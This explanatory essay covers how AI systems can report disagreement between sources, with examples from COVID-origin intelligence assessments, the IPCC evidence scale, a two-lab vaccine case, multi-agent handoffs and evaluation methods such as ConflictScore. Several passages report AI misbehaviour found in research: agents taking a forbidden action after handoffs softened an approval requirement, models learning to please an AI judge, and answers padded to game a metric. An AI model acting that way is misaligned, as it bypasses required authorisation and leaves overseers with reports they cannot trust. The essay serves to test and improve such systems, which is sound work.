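Records that ODNI released in June 2026 show what a row can leave out. U.S. Right to Know's *Newly declassified 2020 intelligence assessment found Wuhan lab’s conditions were ripe* describes a May 2020 report by Lawrence Livermore, a national laboratory, whose analysts gave "equal weight" to three scenarios: natural emergence, the accidental release of a natural virus from a laboratory, and the accidental release of a modified one. If those weights are probabilities, the report gives two-thirds to a laboratory origin, although natural emergence is as likely as either laboratory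 scenario. A system that shortened this to "the analysts were evenly split" would describe the three scenarios correctly but misstate whether the analysts thought a natural or a laboratory origin was more likely, which is what most people ask.

James Erdman, a CIA officer, told a Senate committee in 2026 that CIA analysts repeatedly concluded between 2021 and 2023 that a laboratory leak was the likely origin of COVID-19, and that managers altered, buried or overrode their findings. A CIA spokesperson called his testimony "dishonest political theater". Erdman acknowledged finding no explicit evidence of a coordinated cover-up. The dispute was still going in November 2026. That month, Kamb (2026) reported in *Former CIA officer challenges secrecy over COVID origins records* that a retired CIA officer was challenging ODNI's position that it could not release more. Outsiders can't tell who is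 right from the published positions, because "CIA: undecided" fits both a genuinely divided agency and one that overruled its analysts.

When a source is an organisation and reveals whether its position was unanimous, a system should record this. It should also record when an AI model used as a source gives different answers to the same question.

### How the positions disappeared in retelling

News coverage didn't preserve the list well. After the CIA changed its assessment, the Daily Mail ran the headline "CIA now says Covid DID come from Chinese lab". Science Feedback's *Did CIA conclude SARS-CoV-2 came from Chinese lab* rated this a misrepresentation, because the CIA had low confidence in its judgment and still considered a natural origin possible.

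Official pages have since stopped reporting the disagreement as well. The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025) presents its answer as "The True Origins of Covid-19". ODNI's *Fauci Funded Wuhan Lab Research That Sparked COVID*, which introduced the June 2026 records, refers to "the virus' lab-leak origins" as a fact, with no list of agencies. ODNI's *Press Releases 2026* (2026) describes research in Wuhan as "now widely viewed as the source" of a leak. U.S. Right to Know, which has spent years suing for such records, nevertheless thought ODNI's announcement made stronger claims than the documents released with it.

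These pages are newer than the NIC memo and come from authoritative publishers, so an AI system that prefers recent, official sources would choose them and wrongly report the question as settled. A newer statement replaces an older one only if it updates the same information. None of these pages revises the positions of the four agencies that favoured a natural origin, so the January 2025 list remains the latest public one. A system asked what US agencies think should report that list, with its date, and could add that the White House and ODNI's leadership have since endorsed one side.

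### The IPCC's scale of evidence and agreement

A list of positions is practical for nine agencies but not for thousands of scientific papers. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, uses a grid instead. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out the current version.

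For each main finding, the authors make up to four judgments:

1. They rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, based on its type, amount, quality and consistency.
2. They rate the agreement as low, medium or high.
3. They use both ratings to choose a level of confidence, from very low to very high.
4. If the evidence allows it, they add a likelihood. "Likely", for example, means a probability of at least 66%.

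No formula converts the evidence and agreement ratings into a confidence level. Confidence rises with both, but authors can assign different levels to findings with the same two ratings. Confidence is also no longer a probability. The panel's 2007 report defined "high confidence" as about an 8 in 10 chance of being correct, which made confidence hard to distinguish from likelihood. According to the IPCC's *Annex A* (2017), a comparison of the two approaches, one goal of the new guidance was to separate the measures more clearly.

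The grid can distinguish conflict from ignorance. Researchers may disagree despite robust evidence, or agree when the evidence is limited. Both cases could receive medium confidence, so a summary that gives only the confidence level hides the difference. For the two vaccine batches, an IPCC author might describe the first as "medium evidence, low agreement" and the second, if the labs spoiled both of its samples, as "limited evidence, high agreement", but "low confidence" would fit either one.

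The panel can also report a minority possibility without giving it equal standing. Its 2021 report on the physical science gave a likely range of 0.63 to 1.01 metres for sea level rise by 2100 under very high emissions. It added, with low confidence, that a rise approaching 2 metres could not be ruled out, because scientists don't understand well enough how ice sheets behave. A planner choosing a site for a nuclear power station may care more about the second figure, while someone building a beach café can probably ignore it. The report serves both because it gives the main range, the higher figure and the reason the higher figure remains possible.

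Mastrandrea and colleagues also foresaw that discussion would remove dissent, so they suggested that each author write down an assessment before the group talks. An AI system should save its sources' first answers for much the same reason.

### Criticism of the scale and the current cycle

*Uncertainty* (2022), a book chapter on the IPCC's calibrated language, calls that language highly specialised. *Confident, likely, or both* examined how authors used it in three special reports, on 1.5°C of warming, land, and the oceans and ice. The article notes earlier criticism that authors had applied the scale inconsistently in the Fifth Assessment Report, and that it remained unclear how the terms for evidence and agreement, for confidence, and for likelihood differed. It found that a marked increase in the use of confidence terms continued in the special reports.

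That trend matters because the confidence term hides disagreement. If the ratings for evidence and agreement are only in a long chapter, or nowhere, a policymaker who reads the summary can't tell why confidence is low. An AI system that borrows the scale should always print the two ratings beside the confidence level. It should also define those ratings for its own sources, since "robust" could otherwise mean three laboratory tests to one reader and ten web pages to another.

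The IPCC decided not to revise the scale before its Sixth Assessment Report, which it completed in 2023, so its latest full assessment uses the 2010 version. The seventh is under way.

### Displays in AI products

Some AI products already show disagreement between sources or models. Consensus, a search engine for research papers, has a "Consensus Meter" for yes/no questions. The meter classifies the papers it finds by their answer and displays the share giving each answer. This is quick to read and much better than a single sentence, but it only counts papers. A small pilot study can count as much as a large trial, and several papers may analyse the same patients. Readers can also easily mistake 80% "yes" for an 80% probability that the answer is yes.

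Scite, another research tool, shows the passages in which later papers cite an earlier one and labels each as supporting it, contrasting with it or only mentioning it. The reader can then check whether a "contrasting" paper really contradicts the finding or just studied different patients. This attaches the objection to the claim it disputes, as a good dissent note does. Scite can't show disagreement among papers that never cite each other.

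Perplexity's Model Council, launched in February 2026, compares models instead of documents. It sends a question to three models, then has a model combine their replies into one answer that shows where they agree and differ. This is close to a main judgment with dissent notes. Its weakness is that the overseer depends on the combining model to notice the differences and describe them fairly. She should also be careful with the points of agreement, because models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

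All three displays show the disagreement, but none is designed to work out how it affects a particular decision. A system built for one manufacturer can do that, while a general search product can't easily do it because it has no information about what the user will do with the answer.

### The two-lab case as a score and as a report

With a single score, the system's entire output for the first batch is:

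> Probability of contamination: 50%.

The report below uses the original costs of 40 for a recall, 100 for shipping a contaminated batch and 5 for an audit. It assumes that both labs took their vials from the same carton.

> There is a roughly even chance (50%) that the batch is contaminated, but confidence in this figure is low because it averages two opposite results. Lab A gives 90% because it found bacteria in its vials, and Lab B gives 10% because it found none. The labs ran separate tests, and neither saw the other's result. The reason for the split is unknown, but both labs took vials from one carton, so a failed test at one of them is more likely than patchy contamination. An audit of both labs would cost 5 and show which result is sound. It is equally likely to move the estimate to 90% or to 10%. A recall is better than shipping if the probability of contamination is above 40%, so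 it is the better choice if you must act now, with an expected loss of 40 compared with 50 for shipping. Auditing first lowers the expected loss to 30, including the cost of the audit.

An overseer who reads only the first paragraph will still know that the labs disagree. If she trusts Lab A more, she has the figures to recalculate everything. For the second batch, the report would give 50% for both labs and advise against an audit.

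The system often won't know why its sources disagree, and it should say so. A language model asked to explain a disagreement will usually produce a plausible explanation, and an overseer who reads that Lab B "used a less sensitive method" may stop looking for the real cause. The report should include an explanation only if the system can cite evidence for it, such as the shared carton.

The last paragraph depends on costs that the manufacturer has to supply. Without them, the system can give only the rule for finding the threshold.

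Some disagreements can be reported in one line instead of five paragraphs. If the labs had reported 90% and 60% from the same evidence, the system could write, "I recommend a recall, because Lab A puts the chance of contamination at 90% and Lab B at 60%, and a recall is better above 40%."

### A machine-readable record

Other programs need the same information in a form they can process without interpreting prose. A minimal record for the first batch could look like this:

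```json
{
  "question": "Is batch 1 contaminated?",
  "as_of": "2026-12-04",
  "main_judgment": {
    "likelihood": 0.5,
    "method": "equal-weight average",
    "analytic_confidence": "low"
  },
  "positions": [
    {"source": "Lab A", "likelihood": 0.9,
     "reason": "bacteria found in vials",
     "evidence": "lab_a_report, page 2",
     "saw_other_results": false},
    {"source": "Lab B", "likelihood": 0.1,
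     "reason": "no bacteria found in vials",
     "evidence": "lab_b_report, page 1",
     "saw_other_results": false}
  ],
  "reason_for_split": {
    "status": "unknown",
    "leading_explanation": "failed test at one lab",
    "evidence": "both labs sampled the same carton"
  },
  "would_settle": {
    "action": "audit both labs",
    "cost": 5,
    "outcomes": [
      {"probability": 0.5, "new_likelihood": 0.9},
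      {"probability": 0.5, "new_likelihood": 0.1}
    ]
  },
  "decision": {
    "recall_if_above": 0.4,
    "expected_loss": {"ship": 50, "recall": 40, "audit_first": 30}
  }
}
```

Likelihood and analytic confidence have separate fields because a single "confidence" value could mean either. The "evidence" field under each position points to the original document, so another program can check whether two sources rely on the same one. "Unknown" is an explicit value because an empty field could also mean that nobody looked for a reason.

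A program can check parts of the record, such as whether the possible new likelihoods average to the main judgment, as they should. It can also recalculate the main judgment from the positions and reject a record whose figures don't match. The system should fill in the record first and then write the report from it, because the two may contradict each other if a language model writes them separately.

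### Passing the record between agents

In a larger system, the agent that reads the lab reports may not advise the overseer directly. It may send a summary to a second agent, which combines it with other material and passes the result to a third. Any of these agents could leave out the disagreement, much as the Daily Mail's headline left out the CIA's low confidence.

The loss can change the decision even if every agent copies the number correctly. Suppose the first agent passes on only "50%", and the second then receives a hospital laboratory's report that puts contamination at 25%. The second agent weights its two inputs equally and gets 37.5%, which is below the 40% threshold, so it recommends shipping. With the record, it would average the two labs' figures of 90% and 10% with the hospital's 25% and get 41.7%, which favours a recall. Without the record, it gives the hospital as much weight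 as Lab A and Lab B together, because the 50% doesn't show that it came from two labs.

An agent also needs a record of the separate positions to make corrections. If Lab A withdraws its result the next day, the agent can remove the 90% and recalculate, which it couldn't do from the combined figure alone. If two agents each summarise Lab A's report, a third may count the summaries as two sources unless both point to the same document.

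The safest arrangement is for ordinary code to copy the record from agent to agent while the language models write only the prose. A model that has to reproduce the record may shorten the reasons or round the figures, and repeated paraphrasing tends to make claims sound more certain. When an agent learns something new, it should add a position or a dated revision and leave the earlier entries in place. Its summary should include the record, or at least a link to it that the overseer and every later agent can open.

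Sometimes an agent isn't allowed to pass everything on, for example if Lab B's report contains trade secrets. The record should then keep the entry and mark the hidden part as withheld. ODNI did something similar with the 2025 memo. Readers can't see which two agencies changed their confidence, but they know that two did and can ask about them.

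## Testing whether a system reports disagreement

The usual tests of AI answers can't show whether a system reports disagreement. Accuracy tests compare the main answer with a known correct one. Faithfulness tests check whether the retrieved documents support each statement, and many count a statement as supported if any one document backs it. Lab A's report supports "the batch is contaminated" and Lab B's supports "the batch is clean", so a system could pick one lab at random, never mention the other and still get a perfect score on such a test.

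### How ConflictScore works

Liu and colleagues designed ConflictScore to catch this fault. It has three steps:

1. A language model splits the answer into separate claims.
2. The model compares every claim with every document, and labels the document as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant to it. Supporting part of a claim is enough to count as support.
3. Two formulas turn the labels into scores.

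A claim is contested if at least one document supports it and at least one contradicts it. ConflictScore-Count (CS-C) is the share of contested claims:

CS-C = contested claims / all claims

ConflictScore-Ratio (CS-R) also reflects how many documents are on each side. If D⁺ documents support a claim and D⁻ contradict it, then

CS-R = the average of D⁻ / (D⁺ + D⁻) over all claims

Lower CS-C and CS-R scores are better. In the researchers' main example, an answer makes six claims, each with at least one supporting document, so an ordinary faithfulness test would give it 1.0. But other documents contradict four of the claims, so CS-C is 4/6, or 0.67, and CS-R is 0.38.

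CS-C is the same whether one document disagrees with the rest or the documents are evenly split, so a tester worried about false balance needs CS-R as well. If five documents support a claim and one contradicts it, CS-C is 1 and CS-R is 0.17. If one supports it and five contradict it, CS-C is still 1 but CS-R is 0.83.

### Results on ConflictBench

To test the labelling step, Liu and colleagues built ConflictBench from five existing datasets. It has 2,293 items, each a claim with a set of documents, and 1,280 of the claims are contested. With Gemini 3.5 Flash as the labeller, the method detected contested claims with an F1 of 0.94. It missed about 10% of the contested claims and wrongly flagged about 2% of the others.

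That false-alarm rate is probably an underestimate. For most of the uncontested claims, the researchers supplied one supporting document and two random ones from other questions, which a model can easily dismiss as irrelevant. One of the five datasets uses real web pages about controversial questions. The method wrongly flagged 16% of the uncontested claims in that dataset, or 29% with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the labeller, although there were only 79 such claims.

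However, some of the measured errors came from the data rather than the method. The researchers inspected 50 of them and traced 28 to faulty labels in the original datasets, including outdated answers. In 11 more, a document contradicted itself. For example, one article said that cats may read human emotions, then concluded that they can't read minds. The researchers inspected only cases where the method disagreed with the labels, so they could have missed cases where both were wrong.

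Liu and colleagues then gave three models conflicting web pages on 100 controversial questions and asked for a three-paragraph report on each question. The table shows the share of contested claims (CS-C) with three prompts.

| Model | No mention of conflict | Asked to hedge and acknowledge conflicts | Detailed rules on hedging and attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 0.513 | 0.504 | 0.502 |
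| GPT-5.4-Nano | 0.527 | 0.510 | 0.512 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.539 | 0.520 | 0.558 |

About half of the claims did not account for contrary documents, and asking the models for balance barely helped. However, the claims mostly agreed with the majority of relevant documents. CS-R for GPT-5.4-Mini with the first prompt was 0.146, so on the average contested claim, at most about 28% of relevant documents disagreed.

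The measure may also partly explain the detailed rules' disappointing results. Liu and colleagues suspect that those rules led models to write sentences such as "A reports X; B reports Y", which the measure's first step splits into two claims that each take one side. "Lab A found contamination, but Lab B found none" could then get a CS-C of 1, the worst possible score, even though it reports the disagreement an overseer needs to know about.

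### Using conflicts to correct answers

Liu and colleagues also tested whether ConflictScore could improve answers. They used a two-option version of TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to elicit common misconceptions. Each model answered using ten Google results. The researchers then checked the answer with ConflictScore, gave the model details of any conflict, and had it answer again.

Accuracy rose for all four models. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite improved most, from 84.9% to 89.0%, compared with 86.8% with just a prompt to watch for conflicts. On the questions where ConflictScore found a conflict, 37 of 50 wrong answers became right, and only 5 of 171 right answers became wrong. The other models gained between 1.0 and 2.4 percentage points.

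Some of the gain may come from answering twice, because the researchers didn't test a second attempt without the conflict details. Feedback can also push a model toward a mistaken majority. One model first answered correctly that Singapore bans importing and selling chewing gum but not chewing it, then switched to the wrong answer because several authoritative-looking pages contradicted it. The experiment is decent evidence that looking for conflicts improves accuracy, but the models could only choose A or B, so they had no way to report the conflicts.

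### Good scores for bad answers

The sentence "The batch may or may not be contaminated" gets a perfect 0 on both ConflictScore measures, because each lab's report supports part of it and so neither contradicts it. But the overseer learns even less from it than from "50%". Requiring documents to support the whole claim might fix this, and in a test on 100 items the change hardly affected conflict detection. However, it could also penalise a careful answer that recommends vaccination for most people and lists the exceptions, if each document covers only one part.

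Padding an answer with undisputed facts also lowers its CS-C. Adding nine such facts about the vials to one contested claim, for example, reduces it from 1 to 0.1. An invented claim that every document contradicts doesn't raise CS-C, because no document supports it, but CS-R does detect it.

Measuring how confident an answer sounds doesn't show whether it reports disagreement, because an answer can sound modest and still leave out one side. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues called an answer to a debate question overconfident if it gave only one side and also had the highest confidence rating. Most of the answers from both Copilot and GPT-5's deep research product were one-sided, but only 15.2% of the GPT-5 product's answers and none of Copilot's were overconfident by this definition.

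### A fuller test

A better test changes one source and leaves everything else alone. The tester starts with two lab reports that both give 0.9, runs the system, changes Lab B's figure to 0.1 and runs it again. The second output should report that Lab B disagrees. A different number isn't enough, because a system that averages the two figures would go from 0.9 to 0.5 without mentioning a conflict. As a control, the tester can reword Lab B's report without changing its result, which should make no difference. *CUE-R* (2026) similarly alters one item of retrieved evidence at a time and measures how the answer's grounding and confidence change.

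The original versions, in which the sources agree, test for needless hedging. A system that always warned of disagreement would pass every test with a dissenting source but fail all of these. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) measures hedging as the share of sentences with at least one hedging phrase. This share averaged 0.65 in AI-written compliance reports and exceeded 0.9 for one tool. Some of those hedges were justified because the tools lacked relevant facts, so the share alone can't show how many were needless. Comparing answers to two versions of the same question can show this, because the versions differ only in whether the sources agree.

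A hedge shouldn't count as a report of conflict. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of models' wrong answers contained no hedge. Models hedged more when wrong than when right, but hedging distinguished wrong answers from right ones only slightly better than chance. On the GRACE benchmark, Pham and Tran found that when Qwen wrote that it was confident about what it knew, it was right 79.9% of the time, compared with 28.3% when it wrote that it was unsure. But it used no such words in two-thirds of its answers. *EnterpriseRAG* sensibly requires its AI judge to fail any answer of "insufficient information" that doesn't name the conflict as the reason.

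The tester should score questions with and without conflict separately, because a combined score can hide failure on the smaller group. *From Evidence to Judgment* (Mishra, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models know when to refuse on 736 questions, 82.6% of them answerable. With a short prompt, Llama-3.1-8B made the right decision 82.5% of the time while refusing almost no questions.

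Next, the tester checks that the report attributes each position to the right source. If a report swaps the two labs' figures, it still mentions both sides and gives the correct average, but the overseer would investigate the wrong lab. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues compare the sources an answer cites for each statement with the sources that actually support it. In their tests of deep research products, citation accuracy ranged from 50.3% to 79.1%. The scoring guide in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) also covers opinions that a summary has reversed or diluted, and opinions that no source expressed.

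The hardest check to fool is to give the output to a reader who hasn't seen the sources and ask who disagreed, what each source concluded and why. An output of "50%" fails, and so does "may or may not be contaminated". *LongSumEval* (2026) automates this kind of check by having a model answer questions from a summary alone, with "UNANSWERABLE" as an option. That option matters because a reader who has to answer may guess correctly. An AI reader may also remember a well-known dispute from its training, so it is safer to test with invented sources. If the labs' reports don't explain the difference, the right answer to "why" is "unknown", and an output that gives a made-up reason should fail.

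### Testing after each summary

In a system with several agents, the tester should repeat the reader check after every step that shortens or rewrites the report, because sources can disappear gradually. *ReadingMachine* (2026) counted the findings missing after each round of summarising a large collection of documents, and the number stayed high and tended to rise. Its check is designed to flag doubtful cases, so the count is probably an overestimate, but testers could use the same method to track missing dissent.

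A position can also stay in the text but in a weaker form. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, studied tasks in which a reviewing agent had correctly noted that a required approval was missing. Light summarization weakened or lost that requirement in 25.0% of cases, and compression over several simulated handoffs did so in 97.2%. In one example, the handoff still mentioned the approval but called it a formality, and the next agent went ahead without it. "Lab B disputes this" could easily become "minor differences between labs" in the same way, although a missing approval isn't itself a disagreement between sources.

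A test that checks only the final decision can miss the damage. When Sun and colleagues replayed a set of mostly damaged handoffs, agents took a forbidden action 85.2% of the time. Prompting the agents to check for authorisation reduced this to 1.6%, although 95.3% of the handoffs were still damaged. Similarly, a system that loses Lab B's dissent will still recommend recalling the first vaccine batch, which is the right choice if no audit is available. The loss would do harm only when somebody wanted to order an audit or correct the figures.

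Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, list the suppression of expert minorities among the risks for teams of agents. They record separately whether a failure occurred, whether a later step caught it and whether the team still completed its task. This is also a good way to record lost dissent.

### Two systems with the same accuracy

Suppose a tester has 100 questions whose sources agree, and makes a second version of each by changing one source so that it disagrees with the others. The table shows invented results for two systems, X and Y.

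| Check | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|
| Correct main answer, both versions | 160 of 200 | 160 of 200 |
| Reports the dissent when there is one | 20 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Reports a dispute when the sources agree | 2 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Attributes every position correctly, when it reports a real dispute | 18 of 20 | 72 of 80 |
| Reader can tell who disagreed and why | 15 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
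| Reader can still tell after one summary | 5 of 100 | 45 of 100 |

Systems X and Y are both 80% accurate, and both attribute positions correctly in 90% of the real disputes they report. But Y reports four times as many disputes. Subtracting the rate of false reports from the rate of true ones gives 18 percentage points for X and 70 for Y. A system that always or never warned of a dispute would score zero.

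Y also raises more false alarms, and how much that matters depends on how often sources conflict. If they conflict on a quarter of questions, Y reports 150 more real disputes and 60 more false ones than X per 1,000 questions. If they conflict on a tenth, Y reports 60 more real disputes and 72 more false ones. A vaccine manufacturer should still choose Y, because a needless warning wastes a few minutes and an unreported dispute could lead to a bad release. A general search engine might reasonably choose X.

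Combining the rows into one score would be a mistake. Wang and colleagues did this for their own system, weighting correct answers at 35%, detecting conflicts and resolving them appropriately at 25% each, and fidelity to the sources at 15%. They acknowledge that the score favours systems with a component for handling conflict, and they use it only for diagnosis. A combined score would also hide the drop from 60 to 45 after one summary, which points to a fault the builder could fix.

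### How far to trust AI judges

Language models usually mark the answers in such tests, because people are too slow and expensive to mark thousands of them. The models' reliability depends on what they are judging. Mishra, Sharma and colleagues compared a panel of three AI judges with human reviewers on 350 responses. Agreement between the panel and the reviewers (Cohen's kappa) was 0.78 on whether cited documents supported the claims, but only 0.41 on whether a response handled the conflict appropriately. Agreement among the reviewers on the second question was 0.67. Two AI judges with different standards can also give very different results, as the retest of the CONFLICTS benchmark showed.

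Judges can also be unstable. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, tested nine frontier models on borderline cases. Trivial changes, such as adding a random string to the prompt, altered 2 to 9% of their verdicts. Scripted objections altered 25 to 71%, depending on the model. When deciding whether a political answer hedged, the judges changed 54.0% of their yes/no verdicts after being told that independent reviewers disagreed. Where the correct verdict was known, most changes under pressure were for the worse.

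A judge should therefore give its verdict once, without any discussion with the system it is judging. The Meta researchers also found that verdicts were more stable when more of the nine judges had initially agreed, so a tester with limited time can have people check the split verdicts. They should also check a sample of the unanimous ones, because models often make the same mistakes.

Judges should do better on narrow questions with definite answers, such as "Does the report give Lab B's figure as 10%?" Asking "Does the report handle the disagreement well?" requires the kind of judgment on which the panel did poorly. If the system produces a machine-readable record, ordinary code can answer the narrow question without a judge.

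AI judges may also score answers lower for expressing uncertainty. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) found this bias in the models it tested, while human judges were barely affected. The models in that study are now old, but newer models that score answers during training have a similar bias.

### What training rewards

Developers often train a language model to produce answers that a second model, called a reward model, scores highly. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some answers. A good reward model should score a hedged wrong answer higher than a confident wrong one, but all five did the opposite. Hedging the correct answer reduced the reward models' accuracy in choosing it over a wrong one by 22.6% on average.

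The researchers reduced this bias by finding and removing the direction in each model's internal activity that separated hedged answers from direct ones. The corrected models still preferred direct answers on questions where they could tell right from wrong, and hedged answers on the others.

This is good evidence that training can reward unjustified confidence, but only indirect evidence that it rewards one-sided answers. The experiment didn't test whether a reward model prefers "50%" to a report that names both labs. Copilot's answers were modest but still one-sided, which also suggests that reducing overconfidence wouldn't be enough to prevent one-sided answers.

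Rewards based on correct answers have a different flaw. If a model gets 1 point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", it should always guess. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) proposes subtracting λ points for a wrong answer. A model should then answer only if its probability of being right is above λ/(1 + λ), which is 80% if λ is 4. With λ at 4, a model that estimated a 50% chance of contamination should answer "I don't know" for both vaccine batches. It would get zero points each time, so this reward can train a model to say "I don't know" when it is uncertain, but not to report that two labs disagree.

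Training on worked examples looks more promising. Mishra, Sharma and colleagues trained four small models to judge each document, name the type of conflict and only then answer or refuse. F1 for refusing when the evidence was insufficient rose from at most 0.43 to at least 0.83. The score for handling each type of conflict appropriately improved less. It rose from 0.72 to 0.81 for Llama-3.1-8B with a detailed prompt, but fell slightly for one of the other models. The AI judges also agreed least with people on this score.

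A builder could instead reward a model for passing the checks in the fuller test, such as naming the right dissenter and not inventing disputes. The builder should keep some questions and human readers out of the training, because a model trained by an AI judge may learn to please the judge without informing the overseer.
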